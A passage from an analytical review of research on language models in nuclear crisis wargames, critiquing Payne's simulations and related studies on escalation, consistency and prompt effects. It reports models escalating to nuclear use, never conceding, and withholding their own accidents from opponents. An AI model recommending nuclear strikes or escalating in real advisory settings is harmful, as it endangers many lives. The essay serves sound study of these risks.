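No model made a concession in any of its choices, which totaled more than 600 across the models, even when it was losing badly. Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The mildest action the models took was returning their forces to their starting positions, which they did 45 times. Payne finds the lack of concessions alarming and suggests that the models may have treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

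Yet a player who wanted to win had almost no reason to concede. The lower-scoring action always lost territory, and the rules gave players no way to agree to divide it. Fighting wore down both armies, but only territory decided the winner, and one side's gain was the other's loss. The game therefore had no bargaining range, meaning no settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. The result can't show whether the models would have found such a settlement if one had existed.

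The rules also encouraged nuclear use. A threat to destroy cities counted for only 350 points in Payne's territory calculations until one side had used a nuclear weapon, after which it counted in full. A player who wanted to win territory through such threats therefore had a reason to use a nuclear weapon first.

GPT-5.2's behaviour near a deadline makes sense under these rules too. It reached 450 in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Suppose a player will certainly lose at the deadline unless it escalates, and escalation has a 10 percent chance of reversing the result. It should escalate, because losing a nuclear war scores no worse than losing a border dispute. A government that considered a lost nuclear war 100 times worse than the loss of the territory should accept defeat. (The deadline may not even have caused the change, because Payne used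 different stories in those games. In one of them, intelligence agencies warned that the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack.)

GPT-5.2's restraint in the other games is harder to classify as a bias or a preference. It often wrote that it wanted to avoid nuclear use, and it held back even when it recognized that it was losing. Payne suspects that training on human ratings made it averse to escalation, though he could not test this from outside the company. Accepting a loss of territory to avoid nuclear war would be a preference, which many real leaders share.

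Payne also reports that models read an opponent's accidents as deliberate aggression, and he calls this the fundamental attribution error, the human habit of explaining behaviour by character rather than circumstances. But an opponent that goes further than it announced usually does so deliberately. If a rival exceeds its announcements deliberately on 20 of 100 nuclear-level turns and accidentally on another 10, two-thirds of the surprises are intentional. Ignoring the other third would still be a mistake. Payne quotes models that seem to have made it, but he doesn't measure how often this happened. No model told its opponent about its own accident, although the prompts invited models to consider doing so.

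Payne has very little evidence for his conclusion that conflict sped up when both sides found each other credible. He bases it on a game in which two Claude players that rated each other as highly credible reached the nuclear level on turn 4 and finished on turn 7. But two GPT-5.2 players also rated each other as highly credible, and their game lasted all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Two Gemini players that rated each other's credibility as low reached the nuclear level on turn 1. Each pairing played only one game, so the differences could come from the models, the scenarios or luck.

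Nuclear threats did little to restrain opponents, who de-escalated after only about a quarter of nuclear-level actions. This may be due more to the game's design than to how deterrence works. Payne writes in one place that players saw a rival's announcement only after the turn was over. If so, a warning couldn't have stopped the move it was meant to prevent.

### How much can instructions change?

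Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, tested whether ordinary users could make a model less aggressive. They were responding to two earlier studies. Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five models play eight countries over 14 simulated days, and all five escalated, sometimes to nuclear strikes. Jensen and others found large differences between seven models across 400 scenarios.

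Elbaum and Panter reran Rivera's game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. Every action had an escalation score, from −2 for opening peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack, and the average score per country was 6.37. They then added fewer than 50 words to instructions of about 1,800:

- **A summary of research on escalation** lowered the average by 8 percent.
- **A request to think privately about balancing the country's goals against the risk of provoking others** lowered it by 28 percent.
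- **A request to think privately about ways to de-escalate** lowered it by 57 percent and eliminated nuclear attacks.

They got a similar effect without changing any words, by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. Turning it almost to zero cut the average score by 48 percent. The scoring may explain part of this drop, because scores run from −2 to 60 and a random error can raise the average far more than it can lower it. Some of the apparent tendency to escalate may have been random error.

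Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. One small model is weak evidence for that conclusion. Their scores also don't measure whether the countries still achieved their aims, so a country that gave its rivals everything they asked for would have scored well too. The study does show that a model's apparent aggressiveness can depend heavily on a few dozen words, and different words could presumably raise it.

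### Different answers to the same crisis

The actions in these games came from fixed lists. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, had five models write free-form advice in a version of the Taiwan Strait game. The researchers repeated the request 20 times and measured how much the answers differed in meaning, on a scale from 0 for identical texts to about 1 for unrelated ones. Replacing words with synonyms produces a score of about 0.08, and the researchers took 0.25 or more as a sign of a real difference in meaning.

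All five models passed that mark, and some pairs of answers recommended actions with little or nothing in common. Setting the temperature to zero didn't solve the problem, because for most models, rewording the question without changing its meaning could then produce more variation than random sampling had.

Newer models are still inconsistent. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, questions based on 151 scenarios about nuclear policy. They asked each question five times, shuffling the options each time. On questions about escalation, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43 percent of cases, ranging from 25 percent for DeepSeek to 72 percent for Gemini. In 24 percent of cases, the five answers included both a nuclear option and a non-nuclear one.

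DeepSeek was one of the two models that chose nuclear options most often, but 78 percent of its nuclear answers were to questions that it sometimes answered with non-nuclear options. A researcher who asked each question only once could have mistaken much of this variation for a settled policy. But a model could be consistent without being restrained, since Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and most often chose to use nuclear weapons.

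In Jensen and colleagues' study, the models chose actual nuclear use in fewer than 2 percent of their answers about escalation, which seems hard to reconcile with Payne's results. Part of the difference arises because Payne's games involved repeated decisions. They lasted about 16 turns, for a total of 32 choices by the two players. If each choice had an independent 2 percent chance of being a nuclear strike, 48 percent of games would include at least one. The rest of the difference may come from the rules, the models or the rivalry between players in Payne's games, since Jensen and colleagues asked for a single decision with no opponent to respond.

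Some versions of the scenario added sentences that said the country's survival was at stake and raised a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. These additions increased nuclear choices by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by 4 each for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but made no significant difference to the other five models. This isn't a clean test of framing, because a threat to national survival is new information and a good reason to consider stronger measures.

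Which country the models advised mattered more. They chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons 31 percent of the time for North Korea and 10 percent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues decline to call this a bias, because countries have different strategies and some, such as Pakistan, threaten to use nuclear weapons early.

### What can a game without real losses show?

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026), models facing a simulated border crisis found ways to avoid war, and did so again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They started a nuclear war only when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. This suggests that much of the escalation in other games comes from the goals that researchers set. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their players wrote their own moves instead of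 choosing from a list, so they can't say which difference from Payne's design mattered. They propose a few hundred runs with a single model to find out.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, look for the cause in the models' training data. The classic works on nuclear strategy deal with threats and resolve, and far less has been written about how to end a nuclear war or live with a defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, while their private doubts rarely reach the training data. This is plausible, but League and Dawson's peaceful games are evidence against it as a full explanation, since their models were presumably trained on much the same texts.

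Some of the apparent personality in these games comes from Payne's instructions, which described one leader as unpredictable, cunning and dramatic, with a high tolerance for risk. Gemini wrote that its reputation for unpredictability was a tool. Payne treats this as a sign of Gemini's character, but Claude wrote something similar when it played the same leader. Payne replies that each model behaved distinctively whichever side it played. That is a good argument that the instructions don't explain the differences between models, but the instructions could still explain aggression that the models had in common.

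When models must choose from a fixed list of actions, their answers may not show that they would bargain. Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to some arms control questions, and models chose it in 14 of 24 answers. In all 14, the models proposed conditional cooperation, which was missing from the original options of "cooperate" and "do not cooperate".

Wargames have no real consequences, which affects human players as well as AI models. League and Dawson note that games push people towards action in a way that real crises don't. Comparing models with experts in the same game allows for this, because neither group faces real stakes. Payne instead contrasts his models' readiness to use nuclear weapons with the restraint of real governments since 1945, but people playing his game might have used them freely too.

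Panda and Reddie object that we can learn about models from games between them, but not about human judgment. This is a serious problem for predicting a war between governments, but less of one for studying how AI agents behave. The bigger difficulty there is the lack of a standard to judge the agents against, and repeating a game doesn't supply one. League and Dawson compare repetition to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a precise but wrong answer.

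Researchers can get a standard for judging a model's choices by making the game simpler. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), two countries compete for a resource, only one of them has nuclear weapons, and launching them eliminates the other and ends the game. Nine models each made a single decision, in the tenth round, and only the language of the game varied. Jensen and colleagues report that some of the models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Because the rules and payoffs were the same, a player with fixed goals should have made the same choice in both languages. It is harder to say which choice was the mistake, because launching wins the game, but a model that declines may be giving weight to the people it would kill, whom the rules leave out.
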